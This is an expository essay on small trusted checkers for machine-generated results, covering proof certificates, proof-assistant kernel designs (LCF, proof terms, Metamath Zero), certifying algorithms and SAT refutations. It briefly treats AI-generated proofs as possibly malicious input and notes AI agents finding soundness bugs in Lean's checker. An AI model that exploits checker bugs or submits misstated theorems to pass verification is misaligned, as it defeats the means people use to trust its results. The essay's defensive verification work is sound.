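# Small Trusted Checkers for Machine-Generated Results

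## Why an answer can be easier to check than to find

In computing and mathematics, a certificate is data that accompanies a result and lets a simple program confirm it without repeating the search that found it. The factors of a large number certify that the number is composite. A formal proof, with every step written out, certifies a theorem. Certificates let people accept results from sources they have no particular reason to trust, and AI models have lately made deciding whether to accept such results an everyday problem for mathematicians. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, which he had found with the help of the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof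 takes up roughly 17 million lines of code. That is far more than any person could digest, so for now mathematicians have to rely on a program to check it.

### Trusting a producer and trusting a check

The person, program or AI model that finds a result is its generator. The generator provides a statement and a certificate. A checker, which is a second and usually much smaller program, reads both and accepts or rejects the statement. A checker is sound if it never accepts a false statement, whatever certificate comes with it. A person can therefore rely on a sound checker's acceptance even if the generator is careless or dishonest, or if nobody understands how it works. A sound checker may still reject a true statement because the certificate has a gap, so a rejection shows only that this certificate failed.

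Mathematicians ordinarily rely on trusting the people they work with. In Scientific American's interview *AI Will Become Mathematicians’ ‘Co-Pilot’*, the mathematician Terence Tao explains that it is hard to work with someone you have never met unless you can check their work line by line, and that five collaborators is usually about the limit. He says that proof assistants such as Lean, in which people write mathematical statements and proofs formally so that a machine can check them, allow collaboration with hundreds of strangers whom nobody needs to trust. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes un-reviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", together with code that sets out to exploit bugs. In practice, this means that the check should not assume good faith on the generator's part.

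The trusted computing base is everything that must work properly for a checker's acceptance to mean anything: the checker itself, the compiler that turned its source code into a running program, the hardware, and the axioms. It can be hard to shrink. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), describes a new checker for Lean that comes with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. But he warns that the compiler and the runtime beneath it may have bugs, and the consistency proof itself assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. Naskrecki's lecture notes, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, explain that designers try to concentrate trust in code and rules small enough to inspect, and do not expect to eliminate the need for it.

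Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montréal, doubts that trusting a checker is really different from trusting an expert. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he writes that he believes results Lean has verified, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority and does not claim to know that a theorem is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He has a point about knowledge, and a stronger one about understanding, since nobody can learn why a result is true from a certificate of several million lines. But a checker is an unusual authority, because the same program checks every result, whoever submitted it, and a sceptic with a large enough computer can run it again or write another.

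### Two certificates worked by hand

Suppose someone claims that 8051 is composite, meaning that it is a product of two smaller whole numbers. A person who has only the number must search for a divisor, and trying the primes in order fails 22 times before 83 works. If the claim comes with a certificate, the pair 83 and 97, a checker can replace the search with one multiplication, then confirm that the product is 8051 and that both factors are larger than 1. Without that last condition, the pair 1 and 8051 would be accepted, and any prime could be "certified" as composite in the same way.

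The time saved by checking a number's factors instead of finding them grows quickly with the size of the number. Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, recalls how the mathematician Frank Cole presented the factors of 2^67 − 1 to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903. Finding them had taken Cole "three years of Sundays". He convinced the audience in a few minutes, without speaking, by writing out the arithmetic to show that 2^67 − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

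A claim that a number is prime looks much less promising. To show that a number is composite one exhibits a divisor, but to show that 97 is prime one must rule out every possible divisor, and there seems to be nothing to exhibit except a long log of failed divisions. Pratt found something shorter. His certificate for 97 consists of a single well-chosen number, 5, along with the factorisation 96 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3. The checker raises 5 to various powers and keeps only the remainder on division by 97 (mathematicians call this working modulo 97), so that the numbers stay small:

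| Power of 5 | 5^2 | 5^4 | 5^8 | 5^16 | 5^32 | 5^48 | 5^96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder modulo 97 | 25 | 43 | 6 | 36 | 35 | 96 | 1 |

Each entry is the square of the one before it, reduced modulo 97, except that 5^48 is 5^32 times 5^16. Filling the table takes seven multiplications. The check uses only the last three entries, and it passes because 5^96 leaves 1 while 5^48 and 5^32 do not. The exponents 48 and 32 are 96/2 and 96/3, where 2 and 3 are the prime factors of 96.

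Three remainders on division by 97 are enough to prove that 97 is prime: 5^96 leaves 1, while 5^48 and 5^32 do not. Let d be the smallest positive exponent for which 5^d leaves remainder 1. The exponents that give 1 are exactly the multiples of d, so d divides 96. If d were smaller than 96, it would have to divide 48 or 32, because 2 and 3 are the only primes that divide 96, and then 5^48 or 5^32 would leave 1. Neither does, so d is 96. The powers 5^1 to 5^96 therefore leave 96 different remainders, none of them 0, so the remainders are the numbers from 1 to 96 in some order. Suppose 97 had a divisor c strictly between 1 and 97. Then c would be one of those remainders, and multiplying it by some power of 5 would give remainder 1. But if c divides 97, every multiple of c leaves a remainder that is also a multiple of c, and 1 is not a multiple of c. So 97 has no such divisor.

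The argument relies on 2 and 3 being prime. If the certificate listed 32 as a prime factor of 96, the checker would test 5^3 instead of 5^48, and the reasoning about d would fail. Pratt's certificates therefore include a certificate for each prime factor of p − 1, and so on down to 2. In his system, the proofs for 2 and 3 take five lines in total. The proof for 97 adds eight: one to introduce the base 5, six to bring in the prime factors of 96 one at a time (each allowed only if the corresponding power of 5 leaves a remainder other than 1), and one to conclude from 5^96 that 97 is prime.

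The number 97 doesn't need a certificate, since dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7 is enough to show that it is prime. Pratt's own example, 474,397,531, has a 23-line certificate, while trial division would run through every prime up to 21,780. In general, a prime p has a certificate of at most 4 log₂ p lines, or about 4,000 lines for a 300-digit number, and the time to check one grows only a little faster than the cube of the number of digits. Generating a certificate is harder, because it requires factoring p − 1 and finding a base that works. Pratt also proved that his rules are sound and complete, meaning that only primes have certificates and every prime has one. *Pratt Certificate*, an entry in the proof archive of the proof assistant Isabelle, contains machine-checked proofs of both results.

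In 1975 nobody knew an efficient and fully reliable test for primes. One has existed since 2002, so a prime is in a sense its own certificate, though Wikipedia notes that running the test takes more computation in practice than verifying a Pratt certificate. Finding an answer may therefore look much harder than checking one only because nobody has yet thought of a good method. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that a program can check in time polynomial in the length of the question. Pratt described it only as a widely held conjecture that some questions in NP have no comparably fast method of solution. For mathematical proofs in general, finding is known to be harder than checking.

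### From Automath to the de Bruijn criterion

In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, N. G. de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician at Eindhoven, traces the idea of checking reasoning mechanically to Leibniz and Boole, who played with the idea of replacing thought with a kind of algebra but lacked the means to take it far. From about 1967, with barely adequate means, de Bruijn developed Automath, a language for writing whole mathematical theories so exactly that a computer could verify them by manipulating the text, without understanding it. TU Eindhoven's *About Automath* calls the project that followed, from roughly 1970 to 1975, the first big enterprise in the automated verification of mathematics. The project tested Automath on an entire textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, which builds up the number system from first principles. Van Benthem Jutting translated the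 book for his doctoral thesis, with little computing power and almost no editing software, and the translation came to about 500 pages.

Automath separated writing a proof from checking it, and the logician Henk Barendregt later turned that separation into a standard for other systems. A complicated program that claims a theorem holds may have errors. Barendregt (1997), in *The Impact of the Lambda Calculus in Logic and Computer Science*, credits de Bruijn with the solution of making the proofs public and in such a form that "a reasonably simple proof-checker can verify them". A person should be able to verify that checker by hand. Barendregt named this the de Bruijn criterion. Some proof assistants now store the full proof for an independent program to check. Others use a rival design, explained in Paulson (2022), *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, that restricts how theorems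 can be created inside the software.

The practical reason for demanding simplicity is that shorter programs tend to have fewer bugs. *On Kernel Size*, a short note by Pqnelson that reproduces Barendregt's passage, uses a programmers' rule of thumb of 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a 500-line checker would start out with about ten bugs and a 100,000-line system with 2,000. The rate is folklore and surely varies a great deal with the programmer's care, but ten bugs are few enough for a determined reader to find. The figure also suggests that even a small program may have bugs.

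### Why a program can check any proof but cannot find every proof

A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. A program can tell whether a step obeys a rule by comparing symbols, so it can check the whole proof in finitely many comparisons. Logicians say that the correctness of a proof is decidable, meaning that some program halts with the right yes or no on every input.

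Deciding whether a statement has a proof at all is harder than checking a proof that has been supplied. One could give the checker every finite text in order of length. If the statement has a proof, this search will eventually reach it. If it has none, the search never ends, and the searcher can never safely conclude that no proof exists. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a proof exists for every statement of first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics. Turing's argument, in modern terms, shows how to write, for any computer program, a statement that has a proof exactly when the program eventually halts. A general method for deciding which statements have proofs would therefore also decide which programs halt, and Turing had shown that no program can do that.

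One consequence is that proofs can be astonishingly long. If some formula gave, for every statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof, then one could check all texts up to that limit and so decide whether the statement has a proof. No such formula can exist. Some short theorems must have only gigantic proofs, and whoever wants to accept those theorems has to deal with gigantic certificates. (Narrower fields can escape this. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, for example, does have a decision method.)

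Checking a proof can be decidable and still take a lot of time and memory. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Anthropic asked him to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. The rules of systems like Lean also include steps of pure computation, which can run so long that the checker gives up. Giving up counts as a rejection, so it doesn't affect soundness.

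### What an acceptance establishes

When a sound checker accepts a formal proof, it establishes that the statement follows from the given axioms. It does not establish that the axioms are true, and if they contradict one another, every statement follows from them, including false ones. This limitation matters more for larger results than for "97 is prime", where it hardly matters because everyone agrees on what the words mean and the axioms of arithmetic are about as safe as anything in mathematics.

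A proof checker does not establish that the formal statement is the intended one. Buzzard gives a short piece of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, though, so setting a, b and c to 0 refutes the statement as written. Nobody could prove this false version, so the mistake would come to light. But if a misstatement were true and easier to prove than the intended theorem, the checker would accept its proof.

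Defining a checker as sound does not make it sound. De Moura reports that AI agents have become very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's proof checker, and he published two accounts of faults in that checker in August 2026.

A proof checker can check a claim only if the claim has been stated formally. It can handle "this bridge will stand for a century" only after an engineer has supplied formal descriptions of the steel, the traffic and the weather, and the proof then holds for those descriptions. The claim "this AI model does not intend to deceive its users" is harder to formalize, because there is no agreed formal definition of an intention to deceive.

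## How a small kernel checks a proof

Most of the code in a proof assistant helps people write proofs. It reads notation, fills in details that authors leave out, searches for missing steps and displays what is left to prove. Any of that code may have bugs, so designers allow only one small part, the kernel, to accept a statement as a theorem. They do this in one of two ways. In a proof-term design, the rest of the system writes out a complete proof as data, and the kernel checks it. In the LCF architecture, which Robin Milner devised in the 1970s, the rest of the system can create a theorem only by calling the kernel's inference rules, and the system doesn't have to store the proof.

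One small theorem illustrates both designs: if A implies B, and B implies C, then A implies C. A might be "n is a multiple of 12", B "n is a multiple of 6" and C "n is a multiple of 3". The kernel works only with the letters and arrows, whatever the letters mean.

### A proof as a term

Lean and Rocq treat a proof of A→B as a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The statement A→B is the function's type, the label that fixes what it accepts and what it returns. Suppose f is a proof of A→B and g is a proof of B→C. To prove A→C, one needs a function that takes a proof of A, call it a, and returns a proof of C. Applying f to a gives a proof of B, and applying g to that gives a proof of C. In Lean's notation, the whole proof is

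`fun f g a => g (f a)`

which means "take f, g and a, and return g(f(a))". An expression like this, whose type is the theorem, is a proof term. The kernel receives the term along with the statement (A→B)→((B→C)→(A→C)) and works through it as follows:

1. The term begins by taking f, and the first hypothesis in the statement is A→B. The kernel records that f has type A→B.
2. In the same way it records that g has type B→C and that a has type A. Only C is left of the statement, so g(f(a)) must have type C.
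3. The kernel looks up g and finds B→C. So g(f(a)) has type C, provided that f(a) has type B.
4. It looks up f and finds A→B. So f(a) has type B, provided that a has type A.
5. It looks up a and finds A. Every condition holds, and the kernel accepts.

Suppose a generator leaves out f and submits g(a). At step 3 the kernel finds that g takes an argument of type B but a has type A, so it rejects the term, even though the theorem is true. The kernel also rejects the correct term if it is paired with a wrong statement, such as (A→B)→((B→C)→(C→A)). In that case it records a as having type C, and step 5 fails because f takes an argument of type A.

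People seldom write such terms by hand. They give short commands called tactics, which, according to the Rocq reference manual, build a proof term that the kernel will verify. Users can install complex tactics from strangers without worrying much about bugs in them, because the kernel checks whatever the tactics produce.

This protection works only if the system runs the final check. Naskrecki describes a 2026 audit that found four defects in Lambda Lab, a teaching system. Together, the defects let it announce a proof of a formula it had not proved. The system had taken the tactic code's report of success as final. The repair sent every finished proof through a separate check, and Peano Lab, a sibling system, adopted the same rule. Peano Lab also keeps its own copy of the original statement and gives that copy to the checker, so a faulty tactic cannot swap in an easier goal.

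### A theorem as a protected value

Despite its name, Milner's first system, Stanford LCF (1972), did not have the LCF architecture, as Paulson (2025) points out in *50 years of proof assistants*. It stored whole proofs, on a computer that could address little more than 1 MB and that dozens of researchers shared. Milner designed its successor, Edinburgh LCF, which he announced in 1975, to carry out the steps of a proof but store only the result, discarding early steps to make room for later ones.

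A proof checker must then prevent a buggy program from claiming a result it never derived. Milner's team wrote Edinburgh LCF in its own programming language, ML, and gave theorems a protected data type called `thm`. Any code may hold a `thm` value or pass it to a function, but only the functions that implement the logic's axioms and rules, inside a protected module, can create one. According to the definition on catseye.tc, the system provides no other way to make or alter a theorem.

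Three rules are enough for the example. *Assume* takes any formula P and returns the theorem that P holds on the assumption P. *Modus ponens* takes the theorems P→Q and P and returns the theorem Q with the assumptions of both. *Discharge* takes a formula P and a theorem Q and returns the theorem P→Q, with P removed from Q's assumptions.

| Call | Theorem returned | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| t1 = assume(A→B) | A→B | A→B |
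| t2 = assume(B→C) | B→C | B→C |
| t3 = assume(A) | A | A |
| t4 = modus_ponens(t1, t3) | B | A→B, A |
| t5 = modus_ponens(t2, t4) | C | A→B, B→C, A |
| t6 = discharge(A, t5) | A→C | A→B, B→C |

Two more discharges move the remaining assumptions into the statement and give the same theorem that the proof-term kernel accepted. The faulty step, using g on a, would be modus_ponens(t2, t3). The function compares the left side of B→C with A and stops with an error because they differ. It returns no value of type `thm`, so the invalid proof is never created.

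Each call to *assume* corresponds to one of the variables f, g and a in the proof term, each *modus ponens* to applying one function, and each *discharge* to taking one input. So g(f(a)) is in effect a written record of the calls. But the two designs use types differently, and Paulson warns against confusing them. In Lean every statement is its own type, while in an LCF system all theorems share the single type `thm`, which serves only to keep other code from forging theorems.

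LCF systems have tactics too. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) describes a tactic as a function that works backwards from a goal to simpler subgoals. It also returns a function, the validation, which calls the rules forwards once the user has proved the subgoals. For the goal A→C, one tactic reduces the task to proving C with A assumed, another reduces C to B, and another reduces B to A. The validations then make the calls t3 to t6. A badly written tactic can waste the user's time, because its validation fails or returns a different theorem, but it cannot produce a false theorem.

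The kernel of HOL Light, an LCF-style system by John Harrison, has no rule for modus ponens. HOL Light defines even the basic logical connectives in terms of equality (Harrison, ITP School slides, 2023). It defines P→Q as the equation "(P and Q) = P". Given that equation and a theorem P, the kernel rule EQ_MP, which replaces a statement with an equal one, yields "P and Q", and Q follows from the definition of "and". Modus ponens is therefore an ordinary function outside the kernel, and a bug in it could make proofs fail but could not make an invalid proof succeed.

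### Keeping the proof or throwing it away

The LCF design saves memory, which still matters after fifty years of better hardware. Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, reports that he can still easily run out of memory on a 32 GB machine, because proofs have grown as fast as computers. He also points out that advocates of stored proofs use every trick available to make them smaller. Size is a nuisance, but a proof-term kernel needn't hold a whole library of proofs at once. It can check one theorem at a time, and later proofs normally need only that theorem's name and statement. The trouble comes from single theorems for which an automatic tactic has generated an enormous term.

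The LCF design normally produces no certificate. Paulson says that a sceptic has to trust the kernel, because the system delivers nothing that another program could check. The sceptic can rerun the proof, but only in the same proof assistant. (An LCF kernel can record its calls, and Isabelle has an option for this, but it is normally off.) Lean can export its proof terms to a file for another program to check. In *What is the kernel?*, a chapter of an online guide to writing checkers for Lean, ammkrn says that writing one is "not an afternoon project" but that citizen scientists could manage it. Several people have written one, and Lean (2026) lists independent kernels in Rust and in Lean itself. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents the one in Lean, which can check the whole of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and runs only 20 to 50 per cent slower than the original kernel.

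An LCF kernel also depends on its programming language to keep other code from making theorems. If the language let ordinary code forge values of a protected type, the system would be unsound even if every rule of inference were correct. Proof terms need no such protection, because anyone may write any term and the checker rejects bad ones. But the checker still depends on the language it runs in. Naskrecki's Peano Lab checker is written in Python, where a programmer can create an object that compares equal to anything, so the checker accepts only nodes of exactly the kinds on its own list.

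Neither design is always faster. An LCF system carries out each inference once, while a proof-term system builds a term and then checks it. Checking involves no search, so it can be quick, but its speed depends on how much work the term leaves to the checker.

The case for keeping proofs is stronger when they come from outside. An LCF proof usually arrives as a program in the proof assistant's own language, so checking it means running a stranger's code next to the kernel. A proof term is only data, which Naskrecki notes people can print, store, damage on purpose to test the checker, and check again elsewhere. In 2022 Paulson considered outright misconduct, such as a contractor tampering with the way the system displays formulas, and wrote that securing a proof assistant against it "smacks of paranoia". That view was reasonable when most proofs came from colleagues, but it is less so now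 that Lean's documentation puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as malicious code. For results from AI models, a certificate that a second checker can verify seems well worth the memory.

Both designs ignore the proof script, which is the text the author wrote. Paulson proposes a third approach, to be used in addition to a kernel, in which scripts state the intermediate claims so that people can read them. Mathematicians who distrust computers will get little reassurance from a protected data type or from an independent checker, which they see as more code, but they can judge a readable proof themselves. A readable proof can also expose a wrong definition, because the steps then don't follow the expected argument. Paulson cares about this because, as he wrote in a mailing-list exchange with Matthias Schmalz and others, he had seen many pieces of work spoilt by unrealistic models, wrong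 axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties, but never one spoilt by a bug in a prover.

Reading the script works for proofs that people write for other people. Nobody will read a proof of 17 million lines, but a reader can still go through its main definitions and final statement, where Paulson expects most of the mistakes.

### What real kernels have to compute

In the example, the kernel only had to check that A and B are different letters. In a real library the comparison is harder. Suppose the library defines "n is even" to mean "n = 2k for some k", and a function expects a proof that n is even. If the term supplies a proof that n = 2k for some k, the kernel should accept it, so the kernel has to unfold definitions before it compares. It also has to calculate, because a Lean proof that 2 + 2 = 4 can consist of a term that means "both sides are the same", which leaves the kernel to work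 out the sum. Type theorists call this kind of sameness definitional equality, and checking it is a large part of what the kernels of Lean and Rocq do.

In *Formal proofs are not just deduction steps* (Mathematics and Computation, 2016), the mathematician Andrej Bauer blames traditional logic for the habit of seeing formal proofs as chains of deductions, because it studied what people can prove in principle and left computation to other fields. Computation inside the kernel keeps proofs short, but every calculation the kernel can do needs code that everyone must trust. *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking* (2024) studies this trade-off in systems that keep their kernels small for reliability, and examines how adding rules to the kernel reduces the size of proofs.

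Arithmetic can create strong pressure to add code to a kernel. Lean defines the natural numbers by starting from zero and repeatedly taking the next number, so 4 is "the successor of the successor of the successor of the successor of zero". In this form, 8051, the composite number from the first worked certificate, takes 8,051 successors, and Cole's number 2^67 − 1 takes more than 10^20, far more than any computer could store. To confirm his multiplication, a kernel has to work with ordinary numerals, which ammkrn lists as an optional extension to Lean's kernel.

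Lean's kernel also has to keep types from containing themselves. In Lean, types have types, and a type of all types that included itself would lead to a contradiction much like Russell's paradox about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Lean therefore sorts types into numbered levels, called universes, each belonging to the next one up. The levels may contain variables, so the kernel needs some algebra to compare them.

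Inductive types also add code to the kernel. A user creates one by listing the ways to build its elements, such as "zero" and "the successor of a number" for the natural numbers. The kernel checks that the list is legitimate and generates the matching rule for recursion and induction. It can't accept arbitrary recursive definitions. Lean's *Recursive Definitions* explains that this would make the logic inconsistent, because someone could then prove a proposition P by appealing to P itself.

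Some inductive types refer to themselves indirectly, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of trees. According to a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of the Lean community's chat, the kernel handles such a type by making a copy of the list type specialized to trees, working with the copy, and translating the results back. skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* relays that the kernel bug of July 2026 was in the handling of these nested types.

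Isabelle's most popular logic has no built-in notion of a recursive function. When a user defines one, code outside the kernel translates the definition into a form that isn't recursive, then proves through the kernel's ordinary rules that the function satisfies the equations the user wrote. This takes more inferences, but a mistake in the translation can only make the definition or its proofs fail.

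### A checker in its own process

Metamath, a proof system that Norman Megill developed in 1990, leaves almost nothing for the checker to work out. Carneiro (2019), in *Metamath Zero*, describes a descendant of it. In this style the certificate names every rule it uses and everything that it substitutes for the variables. With modus ponens and two axioms of logic, P→(Q→P) and (P→(Q→R))→((P→Q)→(P→R)), which hold for any formulas P, Q and R, a proof of A→C from the hypotheses A→B and B→C goes like this:

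1. The first axiom, with B→C for P and A for Q, gives (B→C)→(A→(B→C)).
2. Modus ponens with the hypothesis B→C gives A→(B→C).
3. The second axiom, with A, B and C for P, Q and R, gives (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C)).
4. Modus ponens with line 2 gives (A→B)→(A→C).
5. Modus ponens with the hypothesis A→B gives A→C.

At each line, the checker only substitutes and compares, without any search. Such a checker is easy to program, and Carneiro counted 17 for Metamath, written in almost as many languages. Metamath Zero checked a translation of Metamath's main library, over 34,000 proofs, in about 195 milliseconds, whereas the standard libraries of Isabelle, Coq and Lean took over an hour to compile. The comparison is unfair, as Carneiro says, because compiling a library of proof scripts includes rebuilding the proofs. But a gap of four to five orders of magnitude suggests that the certificate's format matters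 a lot for speed.

In most proof assistants, the kernel is part of a larger program and shares its memory. Carneiro objects that in a language such as C++, an error anywhere in the program, like writing past the end of a list, can make all of it behave unpredictably, including the kernel. Trusting the kernel would then require trusting all the other code too. In Metamath Zero, he instead runs the checker as a separate program and relies on the operating system to keep other programs out of its memory. The software people use to write proofs can then have bugs, because the checker doesn't rely on it.

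The checker reads two files. One is a readable text file containing the axioms, the definitions and the statements to prove. The other holds the proofs in a compact binary form, and the checker must treat it as if it came from an attacker. Carneiro imagines a competition to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, in which the organiser publishes the statement file and anyone may submit a proof file. Some entries might be malicious and others might be gigabytes of machine-generated proof, but the organiser should be able to rely on the checker's verdict without reading any of them. In 2019 this was an unusual level of distrust for a proof assistant, but it is now roughly what mathematicians need when an AI model sends them a proof.

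A checker that runs separately still depends on other software. Operating systems can let one program interfere with another, for example through the permissions that debugging tools use, so Carneiro has to assume that nobody has granted those permissions. The screen must also show the statement file accurately, and the reader has to understand it.

### How small kernels are, and how far that helps

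Published kernel sizes vary a lot, partly because people count different things. Wiedijk compared five systems in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, a grant proposal from some time after 2006. The estimates for Lean come from conversations in the Zulip Chat Archive. In 2024, Henrik Böving put the reference kernel at a couple of thousand lines of C++. In Dvořák's 2025 thread *Trusted codebase size*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed about 20,000 lines, warned that some of what he said might be wrong, and added that the boundary between the kernel and the rest of Lean isn't sharp.

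| Checker | Lines of code | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Peano Lab (Python) | 234 | Naskrecki |
| HOL Light (OCaml) | 700 | Wiedijk |
| Isabelle | 5,000 | Wiedijk |
| HOL4 | 6,000 | Wiedijk |
| Coq, now Rocq | 14,000 | Wiedijk |
| Independent checkers for Lean | 6,000 to 8,000 | Dvořák's thread |
| Lean's reference kernel | "a couple of thousand" | Zulip Chat Archive |
| Lean's reference kernel | about 20,000 | Dvořák's thread |

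The independent checkers for Lean do the same job as the reference kernel and run to several thousand lines, including some code for displaying results, so Böving's figure seems low unless it leaves out supporting code. By any of these counts, Lean's kernel is several times the size of HOL Light's.

A determined person can read 700 lines of code in a few days and keep the whole program in mind, which is hardly possible with 20,000. The doctoral thesis *A self-verifying theorem prover* begins with a checker that accepts only the most primitive steps, simple enough for people to establish its soundness by ordinary reading and discussion, and uses it as the foundation for ten others that are more powerful. Wiedijk cites rates of about two bugs per 1,000 lines for production software and 0.1 for software on NASA's space missions, both well below the rule of thumb of 20. At two bugs per 1,000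 lines, HOL Light's kernel would have only one or two bugs, while Coq's would have 28. Many of these bugs would only make the kernel crash or reject a good proof, so fewer should threaten soundness.

A short program can still contain errors that careful readers miss. A classic example is a mistake in substitution. The statement "for every y, x = y" says that everything equals x. If a program replaces x with a different variable also named y, without checking for the name clash, it produces "for every y, y = y", which is trivially true and means something else. Many proof systems, including Peano Lab, replace variable names with numbers that count outwards to the place where each variable was introduced. This prevents name clashes, but the program must adjust the numbers whenever it moves an expression inside a "for every", or the same error returns. The adjustment takes only a few lines of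 code, but the soundness of the whole checker depends on them.

Testing catches only some of these mistakes. *Lean4Lean* (2024), an earlier version of the paper on the Lean checker written in Lean, observes that soundness bugs are rare and usually occur where developers did not test because they had not thought of the possible error.

A checker can also be small because it leaves some of the checking to other tools or people. In Metamath, a definition is just another axiom, and a badly formed one could make the whole system inconsistent. The official rules do not require verifiers to check definitions, and only one of the 17 verifiers Carneiro counted, mmj2, did so. Metamath Zero's checker handles definitions itself, which requires an extra rule.

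## Getting a certificate out of an untrusted search

A kernel can check any proof it receives, but a search program often produces nothing like a proof. A program that works through a billion cases typically prints one word, such as "impossible", and discards everything else. To make that answer checkable, the programmer has to decide which evidence the search should keep. More detailed evidence takes up more disk space, but it allows a simpler checker because there is less left to work out.

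### Algorithms that justify their answers

In the early 1990s, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher were building LEDA, a library of programs that work on graphs. A graph is a set of points (nodes), some of which are joined by lines (edges). One program tested whether a graph could be drawn on paper without any edges crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph for which the program had answered no, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) recounts that the program followed a well-known and correct algorithm but contained a programming mistake, which took Mehlhorn and Näher some days to find. They concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way its user can easily check.

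An algorithm that returns a certificate with each answer is called a certifying algorithm. A simple case is the question of whether a graph is bipartite, which means that one can colour every node red or green so that each edge joins a red node to a green one. Take four nodes with the edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–1 and 1–3. A conventional program would answer no and stop. A certifying algorithm proceeds like this:

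1. It colours node 1 red and the neighbours of node 1, which are 2, 3 and 4, green. It also notes that each of them got its colour from node 1.
2. It goes through the edges and finds that both ends of 2–3 are green.
3. It follows its notes back from node 2 and from node 3 to the starting node. The two paths and the edge 2–3 form the loop 1–2–3–1, which it returns as the certificate.

The checker confirms that the three edges of the loop belong to the graph, that the loop closes, and that it has an odd number of edges. In a valid colouring the colours would alternate along the loop, so after three edges node 1 would need the opposite of its starting colour. If the edge 1–3 were missing, the algorithm would instead return a colouring, with 1 and 3 red and 2 and 4 green, and the checker would compare the colours at the two ends of each edge.

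Proving that the algorithm always finds an odd loop when the colouring fails takes some thought, but the user can ignore that proof. McConnell and colleagues ask only that the user understand why an odd loop rules out a colouring, because a missing certificate leaves the user without an answer but cannot mislead them.

Even a short argument of this kind can depend on a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose a program computes the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node. Its checker confirms that the start has distance 0, that no edge gives a shorter route, and that every other node's distance equals the distance of some preceding node plus the length of the edge between them. These tests are enough if every edge has a positive length. If edges may have length 0, two nodes joined by such edges can justify each other's distances, and the checker can accept distances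 that are too short. McConnell and colleagues fix this by adding a number for each node to the certificate. The number must increase along every zero-length edge used to justify a distance, which rules out circular justifications.

Programmers can also overlook conditions in the checker's code. One LEDA program finds a largest possible matching, a set of edges no two of which share a node, and a checker of about 25 lines confirms that no larger matching exists. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019) describes how an attempt to prove that checker correct revealed that it never tested whether the matching's edges belonged to the graph, which its programmers had apparently taken for granted.

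### Replaying a refutation

Many search problems, from circuit design to combinatorics, can be turned into a question about true-or-false variables called Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. The problem consists of clauses, each a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold, and a program called a SAT solver looks for values that satisfy every clause at once. Here are four clauses in two variables, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

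| Number | Clause |
|---|---|
| 1 | x ∨ y |
| 2 | x ∨ ¬y |
| 3 | ¬x ∨ y |
| 4 | ¬x ∨ ¬y |

No choice of values satisfies all four, since each clause excludes one of the four combinations. A solver proves this by adding clauses that follow from the ones already present, until it reaches the empty clause, which offers no alternatives and so cannot hold. With each new clause it can supply hints, the numbers of the earlier clauses that justify it:

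| Number | New clause | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 |
| 6 | (empty) | 5, 3, 4 |

To check clause 5, the checker assumes that the clause is false, which makes x false, and goes through the hints in order. Since x is false, y must be true to satisfy clause 1. Both literals in clause 2, x and ¬y, are then false, so the clause cannot be satisfied. Therefore x cannot be false, and the checker adds clause 5 to its list.

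Clause 6 is the empty clause, so the checker starts with no assumptions. Clause 5 makes x true. In clause 3, ¬x is false, so y must be true. In clause 4, both ¬x and ¬y are false, so again no literal can make the clause true. The original four clauses therefore contradict one another, and the checker accepts the refutation.

At each hint, the checker only crosses out alternatives that are already false and looks at what remains. If exactly one alternative remains, the checker sets it to true, and if none remains, the step is complete. The checker rejects the step on any other outcome. With hint 1 alone, for example, clause 5 would fail because the checker would run out of hints before reaching a contradiction.

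### Short solutions and long refutations

Without clause 4, the problem would have a solution, with x and y both true. A solution to any SAT problem consists of one true or false value per variable, and a checker can confirm it by reading the clauses once. A refutation has to exclude every combination of values, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra variable. Solvers avoid listing them all because one learned clause can exclude a huge number at once. But McConnell and colleagues note that refutations in resolution, the standard system, may be exponentially long. Armin Haken proved this in 1985 for clauses stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes without sharing. Each step is still easy to check, but there may be far too many of them.

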